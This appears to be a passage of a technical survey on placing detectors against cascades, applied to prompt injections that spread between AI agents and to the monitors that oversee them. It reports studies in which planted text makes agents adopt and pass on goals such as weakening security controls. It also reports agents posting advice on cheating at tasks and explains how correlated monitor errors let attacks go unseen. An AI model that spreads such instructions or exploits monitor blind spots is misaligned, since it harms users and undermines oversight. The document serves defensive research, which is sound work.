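*A Stackelberg Security Game for Adversarial Outbreak Detection in the Internet of Things* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a weaker attacker, whose best reply is easy to find. The Internet of Things consists of connected devices such as webcams and medical equipment. Each device can run a program that looks for signs of infection, but running it constantly would drain the device's power. The defender therefore runs it on k devices at a time, on a randomised schedule, and the attacker picks one device as the seed. The edge probabilities are fixed, and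 infected devices keep trying to infect their neighbours.

The attacker has only as many options as there are devices, so the algorithm can list them all. It then works like double oracle but searches only for new sets of sensors, which is called column generation. In each round it tries the greedy algorithm first and calls a slow, exact solver only if the greedy algorithm finds no improvement. Chen and colleagues prove, again by reduction from set cover, that finding the best set of sensors is NP-hard.

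Their small example has seven devices, three active sensors, edge probabilities of 0.1 and an observation period of ten steps. The worst-case mean detection time was 9 steps with only the initial set of sensors, 5.5 after adding a second set, 4.7 after adding a third, and 2.8 with the final schedule.

Chen and colleagues say that their greedy step has the usual 63% guarantee, but in their proof the defender benefits only when a sensor is on the seed itself. The penalty-reduction argument for random outbreaks fills this gap, because the time saved by early detection is submodular. Since the list of attacks is complete, the double-oracle argument then extends the guarantee to the whole schedule. The guarantee applies to the time saved, not to the delay. In the seven-device example, the best schedule saves 7.2 of the ten steps, so a schedule that saves only 63% as much would meet the guarantee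 with a mean detection time of 5.4 steps, almost twice the best schedule's 2.8.

The greedy version did better than this in the paper's experiments on artificial networks with a few highly connected nodes. It came within about 10% of the exact method with two sensors, and slightly closer with three. The comparison covers only small networks and budgets because the exact method ran out of resources on larger cases. Each average comes from 100 simulated runs, so its standard error could be as large as half a step on a ten-step scale.

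Chen and colleagues also compared fixed and randomised versions of simple rules. For example, a fixed rule might always activate the most connected devices, while its randomised version activates each device with a probability based on its number of connections. The randomised version of each rule did much better than the fixed one, and the greedy schedule beat them all. For the fixed random placement, the attacker picked his seed at random instead of choosing the best one. This should have made the placement look better than it was, but it still did worst. A defender who can switch sensors on and off may therefore gain a good deal from a crude random schedule, at least when the attacker has one seed and cannot alter the edges.

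## Experiments on harmful messages spreading between AI agents

All the placement methods above require the defender to know, at least roughly, the graph, the possible seeds and the edge probabilities. Engineers can supply these for a water network, but it is less clear that anyone can for a group of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools. It reads files and messages, writes new ones, and often keeps notes that it rereads in later sessions. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent treats as an instruction. If the text also tells the agent to pass it on, the agent's output can infect the next agent that reads it. False claims can spread even without such an instruction, because agents build on each other's work.

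The first demonstrations of harmful messages spreading between agents date from 2024. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two of them: Prompt Infection, in which a compromised agent copies a malicious prompt to connected agents, and Agent Smith, which uses doctored images to spread through agents' memories. Later experiments have measured how far such messages travel and what slows them down.

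### How far the messages travel

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to the outbreaks in earlier sections. It simulates 36 workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people, where each person has a personal AI assistant. The assistants cannot contact each other and are linked only by the files their users share. One file contains planted text that gives assistants a goal to remember and pass on, and an outside service run by the attacker helps keep the copies intact. All assistants in a group run on the same model.

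| Model | Adopts the goal on reading an infected file | Runs that reach a fourth assistant in a chain, mixed goals | The same, security-critical goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 24% | 8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 44% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 61% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 39% |

Most of the mixed goals were harmless preferences or false beliefs, while the security-critical ones were for the assistant to do things like weaken a security control. In three larger groups of 30 assistants, each with three planted files, the goal reached 60–80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those on the two most susceptible models. The longest chain passed through eight assistants.

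Agent teams working on a shared task are also vulnerable. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building such teams by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the others' work.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that spread by persuasion, in a team of six coding agents and in chains of up to ten hops where each agent's working context was wiped between sessions. In the chains, the first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings if they had stored the message in a file that loads at the start of every session, and in 17% if they had stored it elsewhere. Since 88% of infected agents used a file that loads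 every session, later agents infected their partners in about 50% of meetings overall. At that rate, the number of infected agents would keep growing if each one met more than two others.

### Is there a stable edge probability?

None of these studies estimates a separate passing rate for each link. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives rates per model, Papadopoulos and colleagues give them per hop, and Xie and colleagues give them per network layout.

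The figures in *Share-Borne AI Virus* allow a rough estimate of the chance that one file passes the goal from an infected assistant to a clean reader. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, infected assistants wrote the goal into about 85% of their new files and readers always adopted it, so the chance is about 85%. On GPT-5.6 Luna, infected assistants wrote it about half as often and 69% of readers adopted it, so the chance is about 30%.

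Xie and colleagues directly fitted a version of the repeated independent cascade model in which infected agents can recover. In each layout, a single passing rate for all links closely reproduced the error's average growth. But the fitted rate was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a mesh, where the agents broadcast to each other. An agent with three infected neighbours would adopt the error in a given round with probability 75% at the mesh's rate and more than 99.9% at the chain's. A defender who measured the rate in one layout could therefore be badly wrong about another. The close fit is also weak evidence for the model, since two adjustable numbers are enough to match many short curves that rise and level off.

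The wording of the message matters even more. When Xie and colleagues stated a false claim plainly, it rarely survived into the team's final product. When they presented the same claim as official policy or an urgent security matter, it survived in 77–100% of tasks in five of the frameworks and in about 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. These figures describe whole runs, so they don't show how much the probability changed on any single edge. But they suggest that an attacker can raise many edge probabilities at once by rewording a message, whereas Tang's adversary can alter only a limited number of edges.

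Changing the model can raise the rate of misbehaviour under one attack and lower it under another. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, ran the same attacks on teams built on GPT-4o-mini and on Qwen3-235B. After three rounds without a defence, 67.5% of the GPT-4o-mini agents were misbehaving under an attack through their tools, compared with 14.3% of the Qwen3 agents. When the attack used misleading arguments about common-sense questions, 59.3% of the GPT-4o-mini agents and 79.3% of the Qwen3 agents gave wrong answers. The measure counts every wrong answer, so some of these may be ordinary mistakes.

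An agent's assigned persona can also affect how much it distorts a message. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) passed news along chains of 30 agents with different personas. Some personas distorted stories on one topic much more than on others, and some kept distortion low along the whole chain.

In the independent cascade model, each infected neighbour has a separate chance of infecting an agent, so if one succeeds with probability 20%, at least one of two succeeds with probability 36% and at least one of three with probability 49%. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tested how agents on a simulated social network decide whether to share a post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. An agent that declines gets another chance only when more of its contacts share, much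 as in the independent cascade model. But no single response curve described the decisions, because they depended on the agent's local context, so a list of fixed edge probabilities would not have been enough to predict the cascades. Once the researchers had measured one agent's responses in context, they could predict how far posts would spread in full simulations, including the fraction of seeds needed to tip the network.

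Repeated exposure seems to matter less for planted instructions, which usually work the first time or not at all. In the 30-assistant groups, 90% of the infected assistants that were not initial seeds were infected by the first known infected file they read. One assistant on GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected versions and never adopted the goal. If each reading independently had a 69% chance of infecting the assistant, that would happen about once in 1,100 cases. More likely, something about this assistant or its tasks made it resistant to all six.

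Some results do favour a simple cascade model. Among the busier assistants in the large groups, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others became infected, so an assistant's position had little effect on its susceptibility. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that messages asking for a specific action, which told each agent to copy the text exactly, kept nearly the same infection rate from hop to hop after a small initial drop.

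Other messages changed as they spread. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a message about AI rights gradually lost its political content, but the agents kept passing something on. A monitor that looks for the original belief could miss the later versions. Copying can also fail more often further from the source. When the attacker in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had no outside service to repair the copies, infected assistants left the planted text out of 32% of their files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, although the later figures are based on few files. An edge probability measured near the seed would therefore overstate the spread further away.

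A single passing rate is therefore a reasonable approximation for one message, one model and one setting. It has to be measured again when any of these changes.

### The effect of the starting point

In the star-shaped teams that Xie and colleagues tested, where one manager agent exchanges messages with all the workers, an error's starting point had a large effect on how far it spread. An error planted in the manager reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could spread only if the manager adopted it first. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks whose links the agents chose themselves. False statements from central agents spread faster and further, while those from the edge often stayed there. True statements also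 spread better from the centre.

Links between agents can be easy to overlook when the agents share a single prompt. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes 252 runs in which one language model planned the actions of up to three simulated robots. Text planted in one robot's observations made other robots carry out the attacker's task in up to 100% of runs, but only robots listed later in the prompt did so. The order of the list determined the direction of the links, and the paper recommends listing robots that handle untrusted input last.

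In the 30-assistant groups, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their group. Files also stayed infectious long after their authors had stopped working on them. One file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, counting the infections those assistants passed on, accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. A monitor on a popular file might therefore be more useful than one on the assistant that wrote it.

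### Detectors on every agent

Most defences in this literature check every agent or every message, so the defender has no placement to choose. *G-Safeguard* (2025) trains a neural network on the graph of messages between agents to find the attackers. INFA-Guard, the defence that Zhou and colleagues developed, also looks for agents that the attackers have converted. It replaces the attackers with copies of healthy agents and cleans up the converted agents' replies. In teams built on GPT-4o-mini, the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds was:

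| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading arguments on common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Attack through tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Zhou and colleagues also applied the detector to larger teams without retraining it. In teams of 50, 9.2% of agents misbehaved after three rounds with the defence, compared with 17.3% without it. But without the defence, 13.3% were already misbehaving after the first round, so there was little further spread for the detector to prevent. The attacks came from fixed test sets and did not adapt to the detector.

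*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) puts filters between all the agents in a six-agent system, instead of only where outside text enters. This reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 43% to 9.5%. Requiring agents to sign their messages cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and another defence caught 84% of attempts to start a cascade.

Real detectors also make mistakes, which the basic monitoring model rules out. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports tests of an off-the-shelf classifier on assistants' stored memories. It flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 memories that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm totals before ordering. It missed four of five planted beliefs that had no instruction attached. Asking the classifier instead whether an instruction came from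 someone other than the user reduced the false alarms to four of the 24. The tests used saved memories, so they did not measure how much the classifier would slow an outbreak.

### Detectors at only some agents

Xie and colleagues came closest to testing a limited number of detectors. Their defence compares every message with facts it has already confirmed and blocks contradictions. It can also check uncertain claims against outside evidence, which costs more. They compared three versions of the defence across three frameworks and three ways of wording the false claim:

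| Where the expensive check runs | Final products free of the error | Tokens (units of text processed) per safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 89% | 21,227 |
| Hubs only | 93% | 30,844 |
| Everywhere | 94% | 57,610 |

Checking only the hubs raised the average success rate from 89% to 93%, almost as good as checking everywhere, with about half the overhead. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the nine combinations, the star-shaped LangGraph team with the claim presented as official policy, where the rate rose from 58.3% to 85.8%. The average gain in the other eight was less than half a percentage point. The result therefore supports checking the manager of a star-shaped team, but it provides little evidence about where to put detectors in other networks.

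Even the version that uses the fewest resources also screens every message, so every agent was monitored. Xie and colleagues chose the hubs by role, picking the agents that combine, summarise or decide, and did not search for the best positions. They left attackers who adapt during a run for future work. An attacker who knew that only the hubs had the resource-intensive check could try to plant a claim that avoids the hubs.

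*Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests concentrating on the files of the most widely read assistants but does not test this. The benefit would depend on the model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others, and the most active fifth of assistants caused 49% of transmissions, compared with 65–80% for the other models.

*The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (2025) simulates rumours spreading on a network of 50 nodes. In each round, language-model agents defend the network by choosing nodes to fact-check, while an adversary plants new rumours. This resembles the monitoring games in earlier sections. The probability that a rumour passes along a link is set to 0.2 in advance, so the simulation can compare ways for the defenders to coordinate but provides no evidence about how rumours spread between language models.

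Two papers do optimise positions, but for a different purpose. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) places reliable agents, called correctors, to reduce a measure of how far the group's beliefs can drift. The reduction is submodular, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. On a test network of three tight groups of five, eight greedily placed correctors cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5, and choosing the best-connected agents cut it to 2.9. The guarantee allows any value up to at least 3.3 in this example, so all three placements satisfy it. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) extends the guarantee to correctors with different prices. Both guarantees concern the group's overall drift, so they put no limit on the harm from the worst seed.

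*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games to allocate limited resources for AI safety. None of the experiments described here applied a worst-case placement guarantee to detectors among AI agents, and a search found no others that did. The experiments described here also did not test a randomised placement that the attacker could not see.

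### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Papadopoulos and colleagues' main defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions. The warning made the agent almost completely immune. They then used their automated search to look for messages that would infect warned agents, but it found no effective ones. In many meetings, the warned agent got the infected one to remove the message from its files.

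The warning is easy enough to give to every agent that it might make the choice of monitor positions less important. But one failed search is limited evidence that a model is immune. The automated search in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had almost no success against GPT-5.6 Luna for roughly 1,500 runs, then improved steadily and found an effective text after 4,002 runs. Using the target model for the whole search cost about $200. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when about 20% of attempts were reaching a second assistant.

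### From simulated groups to deployed agents

The simulations have much in common with the systems people used in 2026. Xie and colleagues ran existing frameworks. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran in OpenClaw, a widely used program for personal agents that saves memories without screening them and allows access to public websites by default. Consumer products such as Grok Bot and Muse also combine lasting memory with access to users' files.

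However, the groups were much smaller and more uniform than many real networks. They had three to 50 agents, usually all running on the same model, and simulated users followed a fixed schedule. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. A mixture of models should slow a message that works on only some of them. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the messages that asked for a specific action, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as Claude Haiku 4.5.

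When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, their usual method failed to produce a message that spread. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect. Only a hybrid that also used conventional malicious software had moderate success, on one model. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts within 72 hours that contained instructions aimed at AI readers, but this count of attempts doesn't show how many agents were infected.

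Cascades are also harder to identify on a real network than in a simulation, where researchers know the seed. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) traces them on Moltbook by looking for phrases of two to five words that appear in posts by different agents, and treats the earliest post as the seed. But two agents may have taken a phrase from the same outside source, so a shared phrase does not prove that one infected the other.

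According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that injections which copy themselves into emails, files and chat messages emerged during adversarial training of its own models, but had no effect outside simulated tools. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits that AI agents made to a German-language wiki for programmers, some of which gave other agents advice on cheating at tasks. A defender who mapped only the direct messages between agents would have missed the links through the wiki.

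## Which assumptions survive in a deployed learned system

A hardness result holds in a new setting if the new problem contains the old one as a special case. Developers can connect AI agents in any pattern, and an agent can forward everything it receives, so agent networks include the ones that Krause and colleagues built from set-cover problems. A method that found good fixed placements for every agent network would therefore solve set cover. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fraction of the best worst-case value.

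The problem may still be easy to solve on a particular network. A team of 30 agents has only 4,060 possible sets of three monitors, and a computer can try them all. The hardness proof also no longer applies if the defender can do something the proof rules out, such as monitoring every agent.

A guarantee holds only if every assumption in its proof is true. The 63% guarantee for a hidden random placement, for example, requires a complete list of attacks, accurate payoffs with diminishing returns, and an attacker who does not know the current draw. If any of these fails, the proof no longer limits the defender's worst-case losses. Her placement may still work well, but she needs tests to show that it does.

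### Two deployed systems

The assumptions can be tested on a network of agents that pass messages, like the groups of assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, or on a single model that serves many users who never meet. With the single model, nothing passes from user to user, but one flaw can appear in thousands of conversations. The last column below is an interpretation, since the placement papers assume something that spreads from node to node.

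| Term | Network of agents | One model, many users |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The agent that first reads the planted text | A flaw in the model, or a prompt that an attacker has found to work |
| Edge | A message, shared file or shared memory | None between users, only a link from the flaw to each conversation where it could appear |
| Edge probability | The chance that the next agent adopts the text | The chance that the flaw appears in a given conversation |
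| Monitor | A program, model or person checking one agent's output | The same, checking some of the conversations |
| Budget | The number of agents checked | The number of conversations checked |

The second system has no useful graph to map, but much of the mathematics does not need one. The submodularity proof for random outbreaks uses only a list of scenarios and when each one reaches each site. Here a scenario is a kind of flaw, and a site is a group of conversations, such as those about medicines or in Portuguese. Suppose there are three possible flaws and three groups, and each flaw appears in two groups, in the same pattern as the three-site network. A defender who reviews one group at random finds any given flaw with probability 2/3.

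Without a graph, the defender cannot catch a cascade near its source. A flaw in a shared model can appear in every affected group on release day, so monitoring one group gives no early warning for the others.

### An incomplete map and an incomplete list

Developers who build a fixed team of agents know which agents send messages to which. They are less likely to know about links that arise as the agents work, through shared files, saved memories or a public wiki.

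The damage from a link missing from the defender's model depends on what counts as success. If an alarm at any time defeats the attacker, an unknown link can only give the cascade more ways to reach a monitor, so the defender may underestimate the chance of detection but won't overestimate it. If the attacker wins by reaching a target before an alarm, the unknown link may be a shortcut that no monitor covers, and the defender's guarantee fails. A missing seed is harmful in both cases, because the worst case over the listed seeds may be much better for the defender than the worst case over all seeds.

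In an agent network, the defender can list the agents that read outside text. A scenario also includes the edge probabilities, which depend on the message's wording. She can't list every possible wording, but she can list a large sample of attacks. SATURATE's bound on the number of monitors grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 1,000 attacks to a million roughly doubles the bound. The guarantee extends to an unlisted attack only if every placement does about as well against it as against some listed attack, and no known test can confirm this for text.

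Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, shows how much an incomplete list can matter even without an attacker. Yang tested monitors on three collections totaling 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a monitor should block, such as deleting a production database. One monitor, a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text, missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two of the collections. Developers had tuned the rules on one of these and patched them using the other. In the third collection, which covers areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts, the monitor missed 53%.

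### Monitors that miss the same attacks

The theory still holds when monitors sometimes miss attacks, because the defender can average over their failures. But to compute this average, she needs to know how often monitors miss the same attack. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks will both miss 4% if their errors are independent, and 20% if they always miss the same ones.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the formula for the cases in between. If the monitors' miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) puts the joint miss rate at

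p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two monitors that each miss 20%, this is 4% + 16% × ρ.

Using copies of one model as monitors makes a high correlation plausible, because a message that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Researchers have measured correlations for several kinds of pair. Yang compared the text rules with four language models acting as judges of the same actions. *SynthAVE* (2026) compared 21 judge configurations on labels for products in online shops. The last column below applies their correlations to monitors that each miss 20%:

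| Pair of monitors | Correlation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules and a language model, on agent actions | 0.01 | 4% |
| Models from different families, on product labels | 0.34 | 9% |
| Two language models, on agent actions | 0.43 | 11% |
| Models from the same family, on product labels | 0.53 | 12% |

These conversions are rough, because correlations measured at different error rates are not strictly comparable. They suggest that a pair of language models usually falls between the two extremes, and that choosing models from different families helps only somewhat.

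Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; independent errors would have produced fewer than one. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With Kohli's average of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more could never bring the total above 2.6. Some questions were ambiguous, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, but Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only about 7–14% of the panel's shortfall.

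*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that strong models are becoming more alike in their mistakes. This measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often they fail together.

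Buying monitors from several companies is therefore a weak safeguard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that counting providers or model families can overstate diversity. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even very different models can fail together if they rely on the same corrupted database or tool. The problem also occurs outside language models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a system of three older kinds of classifier whose joint error rate was 3.5 times what independence would predict.

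In Yang's tests, combining different kinds of monitor worked better than combining two language models. Two language models each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The text rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these models, about the rate expected from independent errors.

A monitor's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in a group. Adding a set of cloud-security rules reduced the rule monitor's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught no harmful action that any panel of three language models had missed. A defender can find such diminishing returns only by testing the monitors together.

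Yang stresses that none of these figures is a worst-case result, because nobody adapted the actions to the monitors. Seven of 560 harmful actions, or one in 80, got past both the rules and the model. An attacker with private copies of both could test actions against them until one got through. If his attempts were as varied as Yang's test cases, he would need about 80 on average, and could then reuse the one that worked.

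### Links that fire together

The independent cascade model assumes that each link fires independently of the others. Suppose a seed has links to ten monitors, and each link fires with probability 0.1. The probability that at least one fires is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if the links are independent, but only 10% if they always fire together. A defender who measured each link separately could not tell these cases apart, because an average of one monitor detects the cascade in both.

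Links between agents that run on the same model are probably closer to the second case, since the main uncertainty is whether the text works on that model at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists using one model for every agent as a risk factor for cascading failures, because the agents share blind spots and are worse at correcting each other.

Partial correlation also lowers the chance of detection. Suppose a text has a one-in-five chance of working on the model, and when it works, each link carries it half the time. Each link still carries the text with probability 0.1 overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten monitors detects the cascade is about 20%.

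This may overstate the danger. If the links to ordinary agents fail whenever the links to monitors do, most undetected texts also infect nobody. Correlation is most dangerous when a text spreads among ordinary agents but not to the monitored ones. That could happen if the monitored agents run on a more resistant model and the monitors raise an alarm only when those agents adopt the text. A monitor that reads everything an agent receives avoids this problem because it can detect a text without the agent becoming infected, though it can still fail to recognise the text.

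### What survives the worst correlation

A defender may know each edge probability but not how the edges depend on one another. *Correlation Robust Influence Maximization* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2020) solves the marketing version of this problem by choosing seeds to maximize the expected size of a cascade when an adversary picks the worst correlation between edges.

A path fails only if at least one of its edges fails, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the edges' failure probabilities. Each path therefore works with probability at least 1 minus that sum (or 0 if the sum exceeds 1). The worst-case probability of reaching a node is the largest of these lower bounds among the paths to it. Other paths don't raise this probability, because the adversary can make them fail whenever the best one fails.

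When two consecutive links each fire with probability 0.9, both fire with probability 0.81 if they are independent and 0.8 in the worst case. When each fires with probability 0.5, the probability that both fire drops from 0.25 to 0, because the adversary can make exactly one of them fire each time. In the three-node network from the first section, the probability that a cascade from s reaches t falls from 5/8 with independent links to 1/2 in the worst case.

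Chen and colleagues prove that this minimum of submodular functions is itself submodular, which is usually not true of such minimums. The greedy algorithm therefore keeps its 63% guarantee, although finding the best seeds is still NP-hard. The algorithm also no longer needs simulation, because it can compute the worst-case cascade exactly by finding shortest paths.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss monitors, but their result extends to them if we reverse every edge, as in Tang's hardness proof. Under the worst correlation, the probability that a set of monitors M detects a cascade from v is therefore

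max over m in M of the value of the best path from v to m.

The payoff of a set of monitors equals that of its best member. This payoff is submodular for each seed, because a new monitor helps only if it beats the best existing one, which is harder in a larger set.

The placement algorithms therefore keep their guarantees when they use this payoff. The greedy algorithm applies when the seed is random, and SATURATE applies when an attacker sees the monitors and picks the seed. When the draw is hidden from the attacker, RSense gives a conservative figure, because the payoff is calculated as if he could see the draw and match the correlation to it.

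The same method can include monitors that sometimes miss attacks. Each monitor gets an extra link from its node to its alarm, and this link fires with the probability that the monitor recognises the attack. If an attack is certain to reach two monitors and each misses 20% of attacks, the formula gives a detection probability of 80%, which is correct if they miss the same attacks.

Planning for the worst correlation between links can lead a defender to miss many more cascades if the links are in fact independent. One monitor at the end of a link that fires with probability 0.3 detects 30% of cascades in the worst case. Ten monitors on links that each fire with probability 0.1 detect only 10% in the worst case, but would detect 65% if the links were independent. A defender choosing between these options based on the worst case would pick the single monitor.

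Wrongly assuming independence can do far more harm. Chen and colleagues describe a tree whose root has several branches. Each of the first two links in a branch fires with probability 1/2, and the rest always fire. Suppose there are four branches, each with 101 nodes after the second link. A seed at the root reaches 104 nodes on average if the links are independent. A seed just after the second link of one branch always reaches 101, so a planner who assumes independence picks the root. Under the worst correlation, the first two links of a branch never both fire, and the root reaches only three nodes on average.

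Real networks were much less sensitive to the independence assumption. Chen and colleagues tested seeds chosen under that assumption on a network of votes among Wikipedia users and a network of political blogs. Under the worst correlation, these seeds still reached 91–98% as many nodes as seeds chosen for that correlation.

The extension to monitors works only when an alarm defeats the attacker no matter how late it comes. If the attacker can win by reaching a target before an alarm, he would want the links to the target to fire when the links to the monitors do not. The worst-case formula for reaching a node does not describe this race, so the defender's guarantee against correlated links does not apply.

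### False alarms and too few reviewers

The basic model assumes that every alarm is real, but ordinary behaviour also sets off monitors, and somebody has to decide which alerts to investigate. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, by Tong, Laszka and colleagues, models this as a zero-sum game over many periods. In each period, ordinary activity raises some false alerts. The attacker sees them and then chooses his attacks, which add more alerts. The defender then investigates as many alerts as her budget allows. An attack succeeds if she investigates none of the alerts it caused.

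The attacker knows the defender's policy and her past decisions, but not which alerts she will investigate this time, so he can exploit a fixed order of priority. Suppose there are 50 false alerts of each of two types, and she can investigate 50 alerts. If she always starts with the first type, he triggers one alert of the second type and escapes. If she picks 50 of the 101 alerts at random, she catches him about half the time.

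Tong and colleagues use double oracle to find good randomized policies, training neural networks to learn each player's best reply. In tests on network intrusion and fraud, these policies did significantly better than the alternatives. But a trained network may fail to find the attacker's best reply, so the 63% guarantee for double oracle does not apply.

False alarms can reverse the ranking of two monitors. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions but flagged only four harmless ones. Suppose agents take 10,000 harmless actions a day and reviewers can investigate 100 alerts, chosen at random:

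| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged | False alerts per day | Alerts investigated | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | About 2,005 | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | About 106 | 95% | 79% |

The calculation is only illustrative, because Yang's harmless actions were written as test cases and ordinary work would probably cause fewer false alarms. It still shows that the number of reviewers can matter more than the miss rate.

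Adding a monitor can reduce detection. Suppose one monitor always detects the attack but also raises 100 false alerts, and reviewers investigate 100 alerts at random. They catch the attack 99% of the time. If the defender adds a second monitor that also always detects the attack but raises 900 false alerts, there are 1,002 alerts, two of them real, and the chance that reviewers investigate at least one real alert falls to 19%. The greedy algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires a payoff that never falls when the defender adds a monitor. She can keep the payoff from falling by letting reviewers ignore the second monitor, but this means choosing the monitors and the review policy together.

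Some monitors refer difficult cases to a person instead of deciding themselves. One model Yang tested missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it does not. The lower figure is correct only if a reviewer is available and makes the right decision.

### Attackers without stated limits

Tang's guarantee needs a known probability interval for each edge that the attacker can alter. Experiments do not establish firm limits on how far the attacker can change these probabilities by rewording a message, because they cover only the texts that the researchers tried.

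If an alarm at any time defeats the attacker, the defender needs only a lower limit on the probability of detection for each edge. That limit may be zero for a monitor that waits for an agent to adopt the text, which would make the guarantee worthless. If the software always delivers the sender's messages to the agent, a monitor that reads everything arriving there sees every message, whatever its wording. The defender must still estimate the chance that the monitor recognises the text, but no longer has to estimate the chance that the monitor sees it.

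### Drawing new monitors is cheap in software

The assumption that the attacker cannot learn the random draw of monitors in advance is easier to meet in software than in a water network. A utility cannot move its sensors every night, but a program can decide separately for each message whether to send it to an expensive monitor. If the system keeps records, the defender can even draw the sample after the attack, which leaves the attacker nothing to learn beforehand but delays the alarm.

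Suppose a monitor checks each message with probability 20%, and an attack has to pass through 20 agents, one message at a time. If the monitor never misses an attack it checks, the attack goes undetected with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If each check independently misses 20% of the time, that probability rises to about 3%.

But if the monitor's misses depend only on the text, it always misses the same 20% of texts, and the total chance of escape is about 21%. More random checks of the same kind cannot reduce this below 20%, because they miss the same texts. An attacker who can find such a text in advance always escapes. Randomising among different kinds of monitor could help, because he would then need a text that all of them miss, or the luck of facing one that misses his text.

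The draw also has to stay hidden during an attack. An infected agent might be able to read its own settings or notice that checked messages take longer to arrive. Checking a copy of each message outside the agents' view would remove both clues.

### Review after the system changes

A monitor in a pipe changes little for years, but a company may replace the model behind an AI service at any time. Edge probabilities, miss rates and false-alarm rates may all change when the model does, as they did between the two versions of Claude Sonnet. The defender may not notice. When Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, the service used an older one for 50 of 112 batches, and for 36 of those 50 the only sign was a field recording which model had answered.

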